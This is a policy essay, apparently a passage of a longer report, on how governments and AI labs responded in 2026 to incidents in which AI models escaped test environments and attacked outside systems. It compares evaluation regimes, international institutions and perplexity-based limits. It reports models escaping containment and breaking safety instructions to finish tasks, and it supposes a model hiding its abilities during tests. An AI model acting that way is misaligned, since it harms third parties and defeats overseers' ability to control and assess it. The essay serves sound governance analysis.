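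### How one demand changed

All four autumn texts support some form of outside evaluation, so readers can follow a single proposal as different groups took it up.

| Text | Who signed | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' letter | Researchers and heads of organizations | Several independent evaluators with access equal to that of highly privileged staff |
| Joint call | Political leaders | Mandatory testing before release and evaluators with "sufficient access" |
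| White House commitment | President Trump and six companies | Independent audits, with the companies' boards in charge |
| Paris declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Third-party evaluation in general; developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |

The demands became weaker once the companies that would have to meet them were signing. This resembles the trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues describe in treaties. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Paris signatories, who also committed to strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognize. That promise could matter a great deal in a country with strict standards, but it adds little in a country without any.

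The break-ins probably made testing more urgent, but the idea was already popular with the companies. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 17 July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body. They disagreed about Washington's role. METR did not publish its investigation of the Hugging Face attack until August.

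### An institution or a convention

The broadest remedy in the joint call is an international institution that, according to the President of Finland, would issue standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI abilities pass certain thresholds. Supporters could argue that governments now depend on developers to report their own failures, and that a common body could check those reports for everyone. It could also decide in advance which abilities should trigger an emergency meeting, which would speed up detection.

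However, an institution that can convene states cannot necessarily decide for them. If it learned that a model could repeatedly escape its test environment, it could call a meeting within days, but governments would still have to negotiate what to do. Unless they gave it more power, it would gather information and set standards, like the center in experimentalist governance, rather than be the authority that supporters of binding rules want. The call for the institution leaves its exact powers open, perhaps because its supporters would not have agreed on them.

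In a UN speech that Garekar reported, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said it is too late to ask for a halt to AI development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine, and called for shared rules that everyone would recognize as easily as traffic lights. A UN framework convention on AI safeguards was one option for creating them. He also wanted every country to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, likewise called for a common international legal framework.

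Balakrishnan suggested that a new institution might perform some functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which mainly helps countries agree on technical standards for communications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments could probably create a standards body for AI sooner than an inspectorate, because it would not need access to companies' most sensitive systems, but it would be less useful if a developer concealed an incident.

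Specific obligations can take years to follow a framework convention. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, but the first binding emission limits under it took effect only in 2005. Frontier AI would change enormously in that time. A framework convention seems more promising if governments negotiate the first technical protocol alongside it and allow later changes by tacit acceptance.

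### Standards and local capacity

OpenAI and the other Paris signatories support common standards built on national bodies. Governments and companies would develop shared methods of evaluation, the international network of AI institutes would help make results comparable, and national authorities would oversee compliance. This would not require creating a world regulator first. According to the declaration, no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks".

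The signatories also agreed to publish evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might include test protocols and stress-test results. This could speed up diagnosis, since an institute that found a new problem could immediately check whether others had seen it. But the agreement covers only "non-sensitive" findings. The repository may therefore lack the material most useful to other testers, who would also need a confidential channel.

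Each country also has to adopt common standards through its own procedures. If the institutes improved a test in March, one national authority might require it in April and another two years later. That delay matters most in a weakest-link problem, such as AI agents attacking computers abroad.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, puts even more emphasis on local capacity. Too few institutions can test frontier models independently, so governments rely on evidence from the companies they want to regulate. Komaitis proposes building expertise in many countries and connecting it. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk involving a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Other countries should then be able to reproduce the finding and use it.

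The model is how Internet security developed after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted much of the Internet in 1988. The first response was uncoordinated. A coordination center then opened in the United States, but it did not become a global regulator. Networks, industries and countries set up their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams began to connect them. Its members could exchange warnings and coordinate repairs without putting one institution in charge of every incident.

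The analogy works well for detection and diagnosis. A team that finds a weakness in common software can warn thousands of network operators, and most of them have a strong reason to fix it because their own systems are exposed. An AI developer whose model attacks somebody else has less reason to fix the problem, because it bears only part of the damage and tighter isolation and monitoring may slow its research. Incident-response teams could help the victim recover, but they could not order the developer to stop the test.

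Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet. The proposal therefore includes common standards, accreditation for institutions that can handle frontier systems securely, and controlled access to models. A country can train excellent evaluators, but it cannot give them access to a model that a foreign company keeps on its own computers. Without a legal right to that access, the network would still depend on the goodwill of the companies it was meant to examine.

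### Limits agreed among laboratories

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a remedy that would not need governments to agree first. They want laboratories to set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's November report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers could pass a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The two also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

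Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text, usually one word or piece of a word at a time. If a text has n pieces and the model gave the i-th piece a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave every piece one in four would have a perplexity of 4, so lower numbers mean better prediction. Perplexity appeals to rule-makers because it is a single number that developers can calculate on the same text, without first agreeing on which of hundreds of tests matter.

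Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in a post titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could therefore keep increasing the abilities that caused concern.

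One company proposed a measure, and within four days a competitor had tested it against its own data and found a serious weakness. Peer review among governments rarely works so fast. But the exchange changed no rule, and the laboratories had not settled who would judge whether safeguards were adequate. If they judged one another, each would have a reason to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment later. If one laboratory stayed out, the rest would face the same pressure that led Anthropic to drop its unilateral pause.

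### Where the time went

The first two stages of adaptation were fairly quick once the break-ins came to light. METR published its investigation in August, and the UN panel had a broader diagnosis by 21 September, a little over seven weeks after the end of July. Detection was slower. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from May to July, and the public learned about the visits to US government websites only in September. There may be other incidents that no company has noticed or disclosed.

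The September dates partly reflect the diplomatic calendar. The panel's brief, the joint call and Balakrishnan's speech all came in the week leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, and the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. If the same incidents had happened in January, governments might have taken longer to respond publicly, even if they understood the problem just as well.

Governments then agreed on goals but did not complete a new binding rule. California used powers it already had. It sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A judgment could eventually change how every developer weighs the risk of a test, but courts are slow and this one may side with OpenAI.

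The other government steps mostly set dates for further talks. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York in May 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop an inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That puts the deadline at about November 2027. A deadline can focus negotiations, as it did for the EU's Digital Omnibus, but this one is not a penalty default because missing it triggers no automatic consequence that governments would want to avoid.

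Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate the Manchester Compact. His office said on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so it is a more promising forum than Paris for reaching the missing powers. But Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. If other governments also wait for the agreement before they legislate, the attempt to coordinate could delay national rules that might have provided useful comparisons.

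Eighteen weeks without a new binding rule is too short a time to call governments slow. The fastest decision among the five older regimes, on aircraft tracking, came 20 months after the triggering event. At that pace, governments would reach a binding decision in about March 2028, which would be respectable for diplomacy but very slow for AI.

### Knowledge, authority or agreement

A lack of knowledge explains only part of the delay. Companies could have monitored their training runs and isolated tests properly without any new scientific discovery, and the UN panel classed some of the failures as lapses in basic cybersecurity. A capable regulator could have required better practice within weeks. But nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably follow safety instructions when breaking them would help with a task. A central authority could have quickly imposed a rule on that problem,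 but it had no good rule to impose, and laboratories still need to try different solutions.

No international body could order every developer to change its tests, but the United States and China have authority over the developers in their own countries. The US government responded to the incidents with a commitment that is not binding on companies. The EU's AI Office gained the power in August to enforce duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the EU had not changed its Code of Practice by early December. Legal power evidently does not guarantee quick revision, although regulators may have had good reasons to study the incidents first.

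The largest gap in the response was the lack of agreement among the leading powers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses, so it does not show what China would accept in a real negotiation. The US-led body that the company heads favored in July would probably not suit China. The two governments were making early efforts to set up a dialogue on AI safety, but neither had accepted a common rule-maker.

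This judgment depends on one recent case. We can't observe how a global authority with real powers would have handled the same incidents, and it might have argued for months about whether they fell within its mandate. The responses also involved some of the same people and companies, so they were not independent trials of different approaches. Bengio co-chaired the UN panel and, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also signed the Paris declaration for his research organization, LawZero. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House and the Paris texts. The incidents were also unusually visible, because the models entered the systems of organizations that could complain. If a model hid its abilities during a test, rule-makers would have much less to react to and would probably take longer to agree that anything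 had happened.
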